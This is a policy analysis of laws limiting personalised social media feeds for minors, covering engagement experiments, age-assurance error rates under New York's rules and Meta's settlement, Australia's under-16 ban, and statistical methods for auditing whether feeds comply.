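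The reports of the briefing omit the sample size, dates, participants' ages and length of the test. They also leave unclear what counted as engagement, how Instagram measured satisfaction, and whether the company assigned people to the chronological feed or studied people who had chosen it. The phrase "as much as" suggests that 50% is the largest fall Instagram has seen in some group or on some measure, so the average could be much smaller.

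Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022, but users had to select it each time. Someone who does that may just want to check what friends have posted and then leave. If Mosseri's figure compared those visits with ordinary ones, the chronological feed would look much less engaging even if it had no effect on anyone's habits.

The figure is also hard to compare with the 11% fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020, but the two need not conflict. Likes and comments can fall by more than time does. Reels had only just launched in the United States when the 2020 experiment began, and recommended videos are now a much larger part of the app, so removing them takes away more.

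The Next Web objects that lower engagement is what the Australian plan was meant to achieve. That is a fair reply to the 50% figure, but it does not address the claimed fall in satisfaction, which concerns what users want and cannot be dismissed as the company's own interest. The claim is plausible, since Facebook's users hid more posts in 2018. But teenagers could be less satisfied with Instagram and better off for it, and Mosseri gave no figures for well-being or for how much people regretted the time they spent.

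Mosseri's best-supported claim is that chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Posts from groups took up more of the feed in Facebook's 2018 test, and the share of posts from news organisations on X was more than twice as high in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. The Next Web replies that these accounts post so much because ranking rewarded them for it.

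### Why the results differ

The fall in use ranges from a barely detectable change on X to possibly 50% on Instagram, partly because the measures differed. The 2020 experiment used recorded time, the X trial used participants' own reports, and Mosseri cited an undefined measure of engagement. If users stopped liking posts but kept scrolling, a measure that counts likes would show a large loss while recorded time would show none.

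The tests also switched off different kinds of ranking. In 2018 and 2020, Facebook's ranking mostly reordered posts from people's own friends, Pages and groups. X's ranking also added posts from strangers. Switching off ranking should therefore have the largest effect on TikTok, where strangers' videos make up most of the feed.

Timing can change even the direction of the result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how people would have behaved under different feeds. In the model, a chronological feed lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months. This is a simulation and assumes users see only accounts they have already reposted, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial. Still, it is a reason to be careful with a test that covers a single month or an election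 season.

Most importantly for the new laws, each trial changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends' feeds stayed the same. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running such experiments, notes that tests using browser software cannot show what happens when whole groups change together. If a whole school class switched, its pupils would miss out on less, and they might post more because friends' posts would be easier to see. Whether this would make the effect larger or smaller is unknown.

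### Teenagers and short videos

None of these experiments isolated the effect of ranking on under-18s. The 2020 experiment and Milli and colleagues' study recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X trial was well into adulthood. Facebook's 2018 test may have included some teenagers, but the published accounts give no separate results for them. None of the experiments tested TikTok, YouTube Shorts or a similar app whose main feed consists of strangers' videos, where the case for restricting ranking is strongest. The Bradford trial will not fill these gaps, because it leaves ranking in place.

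Based on the adult results, removing ranking from a feed of followed accounts would probably reduce teenagers' use by roughly a tenth to a fifth, with part of that time going to other apps if those apps keep their ranked feeds. Use of a short-video app would probably fall more. The experiments give no good basis for predicting whether teenagers' well-being would improve or worsen.

Instagram began letting US teenagers opt out of its algorithm on 2 December, as the first step under Meta's settlement with the states, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Instagram’s New Feed Gives US Teens An Algorithm-Free Option Adults Still Want* (Ubergizmo, 2026) reports that the feed without recommendations covers both the home screen and Reels. Meta will soon have records of how thousands of minors use a feed without ranking, but because those minors will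 have chosen it, the records alone cannot show how it affects teenagers who would not.

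## How platforms tell who is a child

Meta's settlement requires the company to offer teenagers a non-personalised feed, but the offer reaches only accounts that Meta has identified as belonging to teenagers. If Meta mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, she never receives the offer, and the two-hour limit will not apply to her. In New York, from January, the same mistake would give her a personalised feed without a parent's consent. An investigator could find no faults in the children's version of the app and still miss such mistakes, because the misidentified teenagers are using the adults' version.

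### The methods and their errors

New York's rules recognise three kinds of age assurance, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Verification uses an identity document or an official record. Estimation uses a physical or behavioural characteristic, such as a face in a selfie. Inference uses other information, such as activity on the platform or a validated email address.

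A government ID is the clearest proof of age, but not everyone has one. *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025), a response to New York's draft rules, cites survey estimates that 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID in 2020, compared with 4% of those aged 20 to 24. A platform that accepted nothing else would leave those adults with a child's feed. A child can also use an older sibling's ID unless the platform compares the photo with the person presenting it.

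Software that estimates age from a face cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the best algorithms had more than a 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old's age as 18 or over. A platform can let fewer minors through by accepting only people whose estimated age is, for example, 21 or older, but it then turns away more young adults. Rescorla and Cooper cite an Australian trial in which a system from the company Yoti wrongly rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over.

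The NYC Health Department (2025) warned New York's attorney general that false positive rates could differ widely by sex, ethnicity and image quality. A system could therefore meet an error limit on average and still fail badly for some groups of children.

Inferring age requires less from the user. Someone who is offline during school hours, for example, is probably of school age (Fortune, 2026). A teacher would show much the same pattern, so a platform needs many such clues. Meta's software also looks for signs of age, including height and bone structure, in the photographs people post. The company says this does not identify anyone.

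Some vendors check an email address or phone number against other records that suggest its owner's age. This method fails when the records contain too little information. The vendor Verifymy reports that its email check wrongly rejected 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24, and about a quarter of adults aged 25 to 29.

Apple and Google can also pass platforms an age signal from a phone's operating system or app store. Meta's settlement with the states requires it to use such signals where they are reliable. The company also wants laws that would make app stores check ages. Google's privacy policy director objected in 2025 that such laws would expose detailed age data to millions of developers and miss desktop computers and pre-installed apps, according to PPC Land. A child's phone that a parent set up in their own name would also send the wrong age signal.

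### New York's certification rules

New York lets platforms choose how they check age but limits each method's error rate. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the maximum false positive rates, the share of minors a method may wrongly class as adults. The limits are 0.1% for children up to 7, 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it.

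An accredited outside tester must certify every method each year. The tester measures how often the method mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors, how often its results are inconclusive, and how well it resists cheating. The tester also examines how the platform protects and deletes the data. Platforms must keep the test results, reports and certificates for at least ten years, as Inside Privacy reports. They must also keep a record of each user's check for at least five years, including the method that settled the user's age, the date and the result. For the same period, they must keep monthly totals for each method, such as how many people tried it, how many the platform later moved from adult to minor, and how many it turned away for cheating.

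Those totals could reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss. For instance, a sudden rise in the number of users the platform had to reclassify would suggest that teenagers had found a way past the age checks. But the rules do not require platforms to publish the certification reports or their own evaluations, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, so outside researchers will probably not see them.

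The 98% requirement is inexact because the result depends on which tricks the tester tries. A face scanner might catch nearly every photograph held up to the camera but not stop a teenager in Buffalo who uses a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides a user's location, to appear to be in Ohio. Rescorla and Cooper add that a platform trying to catch VPN users may have to collect precise location data. They propose replacing the percentage with a qualitative standard, but the final rules kept the percentage.

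The limits also apply to each method separately. Suppose a platform offers three methods that each pass 15% of 17-year-olds by mistake, and that the mistakes are independent. A 17-year-old who tries all three has a 39% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.85³). For a 15-year-old at the 2% limit, the chance is about 6%. The mistakes may overlap, which would lower both figures, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute is right that future rules should also require testing all the methods together.

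### How many minors the limits let through

Meta's settlement sets its own limits on how often age checks may class minors as adults, with deadlines that run from 27 August 2026. By late August 2027, methods that Meta buys from outside vendors may class no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. The limits for methods that Meta builds itself are 14% and 7% at that point, and 10% and 5% a year later. Meta is presumed to be complying if it properly uses a certified commercial method, but it loses that presumption if it relies on its own.

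In a hypothetical population of 1 million minors, 600,000 are aged 13 to 15 and 400,000 are aged 16 to 17. The commercial limits allow 3% of the younger group and 10% of the older group to get an adult's feed, for a total of 18,000 + 40,000 = 58,000 minors. The looser limits allow 42,000 + 56,000 = 98,000. The New York figures below assume 200,000 minors at each year of age.

| Limit | Aged 13 to 15 | Aged 16 to 17 | Total |
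|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement, commercial methods | 18,000 | 40,000 | 58,000 |
| Settlement, Meta's own methods, first limit | 42,000 | 56,000 | 98,000 |
| Settlement, Meta's own methods, second limit | 30,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| New York, any single method | 10,000 | 46,000 | 56,000 |

New York's total is close to the settlement's commercial total, but its rules let through far fewer of the younger children. It seems better to be strict about younger children, since a 17-year-old will soon be entitled to an adult's feed anyway. Meta has to meet both standards in New York, so a method that only just met the settlement's 7% limit for younger teenagers would be unlawful there.

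These figures are maximums, so a good method could do better. They also leave out much of the evasion, because the settlement does not count "method circumvention" as a false positive, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If a tenth of the other 942,000 minors got around the check, another 94,200 would have an adult's feed, more than the 58,000 given one by mistake.

The settlement makes repeated attempts harder. Where users can choose a method such as a face scan, Meta must stop them after three completed attempts with that method in a day, four in a month or six in two years, counting all the accounts it can link to the same person. It must also look for conduct suggesting that a supposed adult is a teenager, and treat that user as a teenager unless they pass another check.

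### Adults classed as minors, and users whose age is unknown

Neither New York nor the settlement limits how many adults a platform may wrongly treat as minors. New York's attorney general argued in the draft rules that platforms already have an incentive to avoid this mistake. That is plausible, because adults with a duller feed would probably see fewer advertisements. Rescorla and Cooper reply that platforms also weigh the cost of offering several ways to check age, and may give up on the adults who are hardest to check. They proposed a limit on the share of adults who cannot prove their age by any method the platform offers. The final rules have no such limit, but they require testers to measure how often adults are wrongly treated as minors and platforms to let users appeal.

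An adult mistaken for a child faces more restrictions under the settlement. A 19-year-old New Yorker rejected by a face scan would see posts from followed accounts until another method or an appeal succeeded. Under the settlement, the same person would also face a two-hour daily limit and an overnight block, which only a supervising parent could loosen. The person could appeal, but the settlement requires Meta only to decide the appeal "in a timely manner".

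The rule for users whose age has not been established matters as much as the error rates. New York treats them as minors unless every method the platform offers gives an inconclusive result and the platform does not otherwise know that the user is a minor. The platform may then presume that the user is an adult. A child might try to exploit this by spoiling each check, for example with a badly lit selfie and a new email address. The opportunity is probably small, because the draft rules required at least one method to keep false positives and inconclusive results combined within the same limits (2% for 14- and 15-year-olds), and the final rules also have a combined test.

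The settlement's default for users whose age has not been checked is harder to interpret. For the first 14 days, a new user who claims to be an adult but has not yet gone through a check gets two protections, against contact from suspicious adults and against unsuitable recommendations. After that, Meta must treat the user as a teenager "regardless of their stated age". EFF (2026) reads this as applying all the teenage restrictions. But the clause also makes an exception for users who state an adult age, and PPC Land reads it as leaving them only the first two protections. On that reading, a fifteen-year-old who enters a false birthdate and ignores the check would avoid the time limit until Meta assessed her age by some other means, which it must do for every user within a year.

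### What happened in Australia

Australia provides the best evidence so far of how age checks work nationally. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety (2026), the country's online safety regulator, announced that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December.

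The regulator's surveys found a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that 52.4% of children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a restricted platform before the law took effect, and 42.1% did about three months afterwards. The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can hold several accounts and some of the closed ones may have been dormant. Use fell even less than account ownership, by five percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

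Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said that the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Fewer had used a VPN or had a parent's help, perhaps because they didn't need to.

A separate study in the *British Medical Journal* had similar findings. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law until three months after it began, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s were still using at least one restricted platform each week, lead researcher Courtney Barnes says in NPR's *Study finds Australia’s social media ban for children has barely affected access*. AAP reported that about two-thirds of participants had met an age check,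 most often one that only asked for their age. It also reported that 54% kept using their own accounts, but that is a poor measure of evasion because it includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law does not restrict. Those who got round the restrictions mostly used other people's accounts or new ones with a fake age, and rarely mentioned VPNs, according to Central FM.

These results mostly show what happens when platforms do not carry out age checks properly, so they do not establish that the checks themselves fail. In March the regulator said it was investigating five platforms, and its compliance report found that platforms were allowing unlimited attempts at face scans, as Shepparton News reported. Securing a penalty is harder. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must prove a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and that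 finding some children with accounts is not enough.

New York's law should make the most common failure in Australia easier to punish, because a platform that gives someone a personalised feed without establishing their age has generally broken the law. Teenagers will also have less reason to lie about their age than in Australia, because a fourteen-year-old who tells the truth keeps the account. They may have just as much reason to lie on a video app whose non-personalised feed is almost empty.

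The share of Australian parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which is a concern for laws that rely on parents.

### The privacy objection

A platform can't identify children without assessing adults too. NetChoice argues that New York's rules will make every user hand over sensitive identifying information, creating a new target for data breaches. EFF makes a similar objection to Meta's settlement and adds that age checks threaten online anonymity.

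EFF also finds gaps in the settlement's rules on deleting data. Meta must delete what it collects for an age check within a "reasonable period of time", which the settlement does not define. Meta can keep data about which method a user used for as long as it needs that data to detect cheating, and then has 90 days to delete it. The deletion rules do not cover the user's stated age or the result of the check.

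In its comments on New York's draft rules, EPIC (2025) suggested that a platform could turn personalised feeds off for everyone and check the age only of people who ask to turn them on. It also suggested that platforms could use data they already hold instead of collecting more. NetChoice's claim about every user is too strong, because New York allows a platform to give anyone a non-personalised feed without an age check. But most adults might ask for the personalised feed, so this approach might avoid few checks. EPIC's first suggestion would not satisfy the settlement, which requires Meta to apply an age check to every user in the participating states.

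The second suggestion, inferring age from existing data, means examining what people do on the platform. A law meant to stop companies from using children's behaviour to rank their feeds would therefore give them another reason to analyse that behaviour.

New York's rules reduce the risk in other ways. According to Net Influencer, platforms must collect as little data as possible and delete or de-identify it immediately after use. They must still keep each user's age status for five years. A leak of those records could expose which accounts belong to minors, but they are far less sensitive than passports and face scans.

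Rescorla and Cooper urged New York to require platforms to use zero-knowledge proofs once phone operating systems widely support them. This cryptographic technique lets someone prove they are over 18 without revealing their identity or exact age. An adult would still need a trustworthy record of their age to create the proof, so those without an ID might have to use one of the less accurate methods.

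## How to test whether a feed obeys the rule

A platform that has correctly identified a child may still show that child the wrong feed. How easily an inspector can find out depends mainly on how lawmakers wrote the rule. An inspector can check a rule that describes the feed itself by looking at the screen, but the screen doesn't show whether a platform has followed a rule that restricts the data behind the feed or the aim of the software. The table lists the rules from easiest to hardest to check.

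| Rule | What the inspector needs | What reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | The follow list and the time of each post | A post that is missing, added or out of order |
| The same popular posts for everyone | Two or more feeds opened at the same moment | A difference that depends on the user |
| No behavioural signals | Accounts that differ only in behaviour, or records of the data used | Feeds that differ more than chance explains |
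| Only what the child asked for | Accounts that differ in behaviour and accounts that differ in requests | A feed that follows behaviour or ignores requests |
| No optimisation for engagement | The system's objective, weights and experiment records | Evidence that the company chose changes because they raised engagement |

### Recomputing a chronological feed

To check a chronological feed, an inspector collects the posts that the child's followed accounts published, sorts them by time and compares the result with what the app displayed. The inspector does not need to know how the platform's software works.

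The girl from earlier follows 150 accounts that together publish 80 posts a day. Suppose the app showed her 76 posts, of which 74 came from accounts she follows, in the right order, and two were suggestions from accounts she doesn't follow. The two suggestions break the rule, and the platform has to explain why six posts from accounts she follows are missing.

The inspector must record the feed and the follow list at the same time, because people delete posts and unfollow accounts. Researchers already do much of this without help from platforms. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts that logged in twice a day for just over three weeks in November 2022, while a script saved the first 50 posts of both the ranked and the chronological feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* used a browser extension to record posts as they appeared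 on real participants' screens. Both methods ran in a web browser, and phone apps are harder to record.

A feed that shows everyone the same popular posts is almost as easy to check. Two accounts that open it at the same moment should see the same list. If the platform rotates posts at random, the lists will differ, but the differences should not depend on who the users are.

### Spam removal and safety demotion

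The six posts may be missing for legitimate reasons. People delete their posts, children block accounts, and platforms remove spam and illegal material. The rule needs an exception for such removals to keep fraud out of children's feeds, but if the exception is vague, a platform could rebuild its ranking by dropping dull posts as "low quality".

A platform can make its exceptions checkable by logging every removal with the time, the reason and the version of the software that made the decision. If six posts are missing from a girl's feed, the log might show that authors deleted two and a spam filter removed three, with no entry for the sixth. The unexplained removal is either a breach of the rule or a fault. For the three posts removed as spam, the inspector can check the feeds of other minors who follow the same authors. A spam filter that judges only the post removes it for everyone, so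 if a post is missing from the girl's feed but appears in theirs, the platform was choosing posts for her, unless her own blocks removed it.

People also have to read a random sample of the removed posts, because labels can be misleading. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that X's language model, Grok, marks posts as spam or low quality, but that X's public code doesn't define those terms. They also cite leaked files from Meta's Muse agent, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. They accept that publishing all moderation rules would help spammers evade them, which is a reason to show the definitions to an auditor rather than the public.

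Moving a harmful post down a chronological feed breaks the time order, so a rule should require platforms either to remove the post or to leave it in place. In a popularity feed, a platform can demote the post by multiplying its score by a safety factor, and the inspector only has to confirm that the factor is the same for every minor.

### The logic of a counterfactual test

Testing a ban on behavioural signals means comparing the feed a child received with the feed the child would have received after behaving differently, which nobody saw. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, turn rules of this kind into a statistical test. They write the rule as a requirement that the filtering algorithm F behave similarly under inputs x and x′ for every pair (x, x′) in a set S. The inputs are whatever the platform uses to build a feed, such as the follow list, past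 behaviour and the posts available. For a ban on behavioural signals, S contains the inputs for pairs of users, real or invented, who differ only in what they have watched, liked and skipped.

The word "similarly" needs a definition, and Cen and Shah base theirs on decisions. Two feeds are similar if nobody could tell, from the decisions people made after seeing them, that the inputs had differed. An auditor cannot observe those decisions, so the test compares the feeds as the most impressionable possible reader would take them in. It treats each feed as *m* posts drawn from an underlying mix, which *r* numbers, together called θ, describe. The platform fails if:

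**(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)**

- θ̃ and θ̃′ are the mixes that the auditor estimates from the two feeds.
- I(θ̃), the Fisher information, measures how much each post reveals about the mix. It is smaller when the feed is more varied.
- χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a value from the standard chi-squared table.
- ε is the chance of wrongly failing a compliant platform, which the auditor sets in advance.

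Suppose an auditor looks only at the share of football videos. Then r = 1 and I = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). One test account has skipped football videos, another has watched them, and each is then shown 200 videos. The first feed has 20 football videos (10%) and the second has 36 (18%). The left side of the test is 0.08² × 11.1 = 0.071. With ε at 5%, the right side is (2/200) × 3.84 = 0.038. The left side is larger, so the platform fails. If the second feed had contained 25 football videos, the left side would have been 0.007 and the platform would have passed.

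With 200 videos per account, the platform fails the test once football reaches 16% of the second feed, and with 2,000 the threshold drops to about 12%. Detecting small violations therefore requires watching many videos.

The auditor only has to run the algorithm and look at its output, so the test still works after the platform changes its software. The auditor can also test many pairs, but at ε = 5% a compliant platform would fail about five tests in 100, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how many failures to tolerate. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the method to inspections that continue over time. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) compares a platform's feed with a baseline feed, and the child's own chronological feed would be a natural choice.

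The error guarantee holds only for large feeds whose posts are independent draws, but real platforms deliberately space out similar videos. A more serious problem is that the test is more lenient than New York's law, which forbids feeds that use the child's data at all. The test checks only whether the feeds are similar. Cen and Shah prove that under certain conditions a platform can pass without losing anything it cares about, because a more varied feed makes the test easier to pass. If half of the first feed were football, the value of I would fall from 11.1 to 4, and a gap of nearly 10 percentage points would pass, compared with just under 6 before. They welcome this because it rewards platforms for variety. An inspector enforcing a ban on certain data needs a stricter test, in which any reliable effect of the child's behaviour on the feed counts as a breach.

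### A worked test with paired accounts

Comparing accounts in threes gives such a test:

1. Create three accounts, A, A′ and B, with the same stated age, follow list, type of phone and location.
2. For a week, use all three at the same hours. A and A′ skip every football video. B watches them to the end, replays some and likes them.
3. Open the three feeds at the same moment and save the first 100 posts of each.
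4. Measure the overlap between A and A′ and between A and B. Overlap is the number of posts in both feeds divided by the number in either. Two feeds of 100 posts that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 43%.
5. Note whether A overlaps more with A′ than with B.

If behaviour has no influence, A′ and B are interchangeable, so A is equally likely to be closer to either. The chance of A being closer to A′ in at least 15 of 20 sets of three accounts is then 2.1%, the same as the chance of getting at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. A result of 15 or more is good evidence that the platform uses behaviour. If behaviour makes A′ the closer match 80% of the time, the inspector has an 80% chance of reaching 15. The test counts sets of accounts instead of posts, so it doesn't matter that posts within one feed depend on each other.

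The account that copies A is essential because accounts that behave identically still get different feeds, and an inspector who ran only A and B would mistake those differences for personalisation. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts that did exactly the same things at the same time. The hashtags (topic labels that creators add) on the videos shown to each pair had an average similarity of only 10%. Across all control accounts under the same set-up, the average was 11%, with a range from 2% to 28%. An earlier study had found 35%.

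The result also depends on how the inspector measures similarity. When Mosnar and colleagues counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched even partly, similarity between control accounts in one comparison rose to between 80% and 90%. The inspector should therefore choose the measure before collecting any data.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues used paired accounts to check compliance with the EU's ban on advertising to minors based on profiling. In December 2025 they ran accounts in Germany that posed as 16- and 17-year-olds, each matched with an account aged 20 or 21 with the same interest. After a day of training, software used each account for an hour a day for ten days, watching and liking videos on its topic and skipping the rest. The three pairs they analysed, for beauty, fitness and gaming, were shown 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classed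 1,346 as advertising. The model agreed with human checkers about 90% of the time.

The researchers compared each account with accounts of the same age that had other interests, to separate personalisation from a topic's general popularity. Among advertising that TikTok was not paid to show, such as influencers' promotions, 92% of what the 16-year-old interested in beauty saw was about beauty, compared with 6% for the other minors. The equivalent gap was at least 84 percentage points for each of the three minors. The researchers found no consistent targeting of minors in formal advertisements, the only kind the ban covers.

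The finding on influencers' promotions is strong because the gap is large. The finding that TikTok obeyed the ban is weaker, because the three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them. The researchers' statistical test also treated each advertisement as independent, although there was only one minor account for each interest. A test for a subtle breach of a feed rule would need many more accounts.

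For a feed based on requests, the inspector runs the comparison twice, once changing what an account watches, which should not affect the feed, and once changing the topics it asks for, which should. The second check catches topic settings that do nothing. In Europe the inspector should also save the advertisements, because *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the right to an option without profiling covers them too.

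Platforms may treat test accounts differently from real ones. As one safeguard, an inspector can request the account's data from the platform after the test. When Mosnar and colleagues did this with TikTok, the viewing histories matched what their accounts had done, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions taken in the phone app appeared as expected. A feed that ignored the missing likes would have looked compliant because TikTok had never recorded them. Tests should therefore run in the phone app where possible.

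Inspectors can make test accounts more realistic by keeping them for longer and giving them several interests, as Solarova and colleagues recommend for future studies. They should check that each account's internet connection is in the intended place, since some of the connections that Mosnar and colleagues rented were not in the advertised country. The best safeguard is to compare the results with feeds from real teenagers.

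Testing with these accounts also takes a lot of work. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier studies, partly because the website kept changing and the original code was incomplete or missing. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. A regulator that maintained its own software would spend less on each test, but would still need spare accounts and staff to watch them.

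### How many sessions to sample

Test accounts show whether a platform can break the rule, but not how often it does so for real children. To measure that, an inspector has to take a random sample of all minors' sessions.

If a share *p* of minors' sessions break the rule, the chance that *n* random sessions all show no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

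| Share of sessions that break the rule | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the inspector checks 300 sessions and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that violations affect fewer than about 1% of sessions, whether minors had a million sessions that month or a billion. On a platform where minors have 10 million sessions a day, that could still mean almost 100,000 sessions with violations daily.

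The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation. An inspector who catches only half of them needs 598 sessions instead of 299. The sessions must also come from different children. Suppose a fault affects every session of 1% of children, and the inspector takes ten sessions from each of 30 children. The chance of finding the fault is only 26%, because the sample contains 30 independent cases.

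False alarms matter as much, because a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions will flag about three in a sample of 300 from a compliant platform. The inspector should therefore treat a flagged session as a reason to look at the records behind it.

### Where the evidence can come from

| Source of evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether behaviour changes the feed | Artificial users and noisy feeds |
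| Data donation | What real users received | Volunteers, and no record of why each post appeared |
| Logs and code | Which data the system used, and its aim | The platform supplies the records |
| Cryptographic proofs | That the declared software ran | Slow and costly for large models |

**Data donation.** EU law gives people the right to a copy of the data companies hold about them, which they can pass to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that these records are better than people's accounts of their own habits, which can be unreliable, and better than data researchers collect from public pages, which mostly covers popular videos.

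Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (*TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, 2024) used histories from 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million views. They analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many. Their software labelled a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier activity, for example because it shared a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end.

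Slightly over half of the videos met that test, but some matches happen by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still met the test. After allowing for chance matches, they concluded that TikTok had personalised 30% to 50% of the videos. For five automated accounts that behaved at random, 31% of videos met the test.

An inspector could use the same method to check whether a new rule had worked. If it had, the share of linked videos should have fallen from about half towards 20%, not to zero. A feed of followed accounts would need a different check, because the same creators keep appearing in it by design.

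Volunteers are not a random sample, so the arithmetic for 300 sessions doesn't strictly apply to them. Teenagers who agree to share their viewing history may differ from those who refuse. The records can also be incomplete. Vombatkere and colleagues could not get details for about 800,000 of the 4.9 million different videos, because someone had deleted them or made the account private.

If the regulator has the legal power to access the platform's systems, an inspector can test the feed much more precisely than with test accounts. The inspector draws a random session from the logs, runs the ranking software on the recorded inputs, and confirms that it returns the posts the child saw. The inspector then deletes the child's viewing history from the inputs and runs the software again, holding every other input and any random choices fixed. If the feed obeys a ban on behavioural signals, it will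 not change. This is the same comparison Cen and Shah make, without the noise that makes results from test accounts hard to interpret.

The platform supplies the logs, so the inspector has to confirm that they are true. One simple check is to run test accounts, record their screens, and later look for those sessions in the logs. Inspectors should also publish their methods and error rates. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors said they had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that it separates minors from adults, but gave no method or figures.

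**Code.** Reading the code can show which data reaches the ranking system, if the code is complete. When Twitter published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that models learn how to rank posts from data about past engagement, and that Twitter had released neither the models nor the data. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 release, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the data and software behind it. They sorted the parts into four levels:

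| Level | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are excluded |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The reduction for strangers' posts |
| Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | The ranking model and Grok's labels |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

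Researchers found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not released. The missing pieces included the full list of inputs to the main ranking model, which an inspector would need to enforce a ban on behavioural signals. X also set all 30 ranking weights to zero in the release and kept the real values elsewhere. It has since published working weights, which help more in testing a rule about engagement than a rule about what data the feed may use.

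Bekavac and Mayer also found leftover code in the 2025 release. Older versions multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for people who followed them and by two for everyone else. Parts of that code remain, but the current feed never uses them, so a hasty reader would report a boost that no longer exists. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes. The most direct way to check is to run the software on logged sessions, as described above.

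### Proving what a feed is for

A ban on optimising for engagement is the hardest rule to check, because feeds with different aims can look the same. If a football video appears above a piano lesson, the platform may be trying to get more comments, or it may have found that the teenager values football more, and watching the feed for longer will not show which.

The weights help because they show which predicted actions the system rewards. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. But a lower weight on replies doesn't prove the company has stopped pursuing engagement, because it may have raised the weight on viewing time or trained its models to predict return visits.

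A platform's records of its own experiments are better evidence of purpose, because they show what each change to the feed did and whether the company kept it. For example, an auditor might find 40 tests in which time spent and users' survey ratings moved in opposite directions, and that the company adopted the version with more time spent in 34 of them. That pattern would show that the company was aiming to increase time spent, whatever it claimed in its policy documents.

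Even an auditor with full access needs a threshold for how much weight a feed may give to what people watch or like. Almost any useful feed gives this some weight, so a law that bans "optimising for engagement" without setting a limit would leave the auditor to choose one.

### Cryptographic proofs

Platforms resist showing outsiders their models, and regulators may not want copies of children's data. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with both problems. These cryptographic methods let a company prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used.

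*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZKAUDIT. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and data, so that it cannot swap them later. An auditor then sends the company a question written as a calculation. The company runs it on the hidden model and returns the answer with a proof, which anyone can check in about a hundredth of a second.

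Researchers tested their auditing method on a small recommender system trained on film ratings from 6,040 users. One audit checked whether the system was placing an item lower than the model's own scores implied. Estimating the item's position cost $0.42 to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 to within one point. A counterfactual audit, which required training the model twice to see what a change would do, cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that a large American company spends on an average financial audit, but auditing a social media platform would cost more than their test did, because its models and data are vastly larger.

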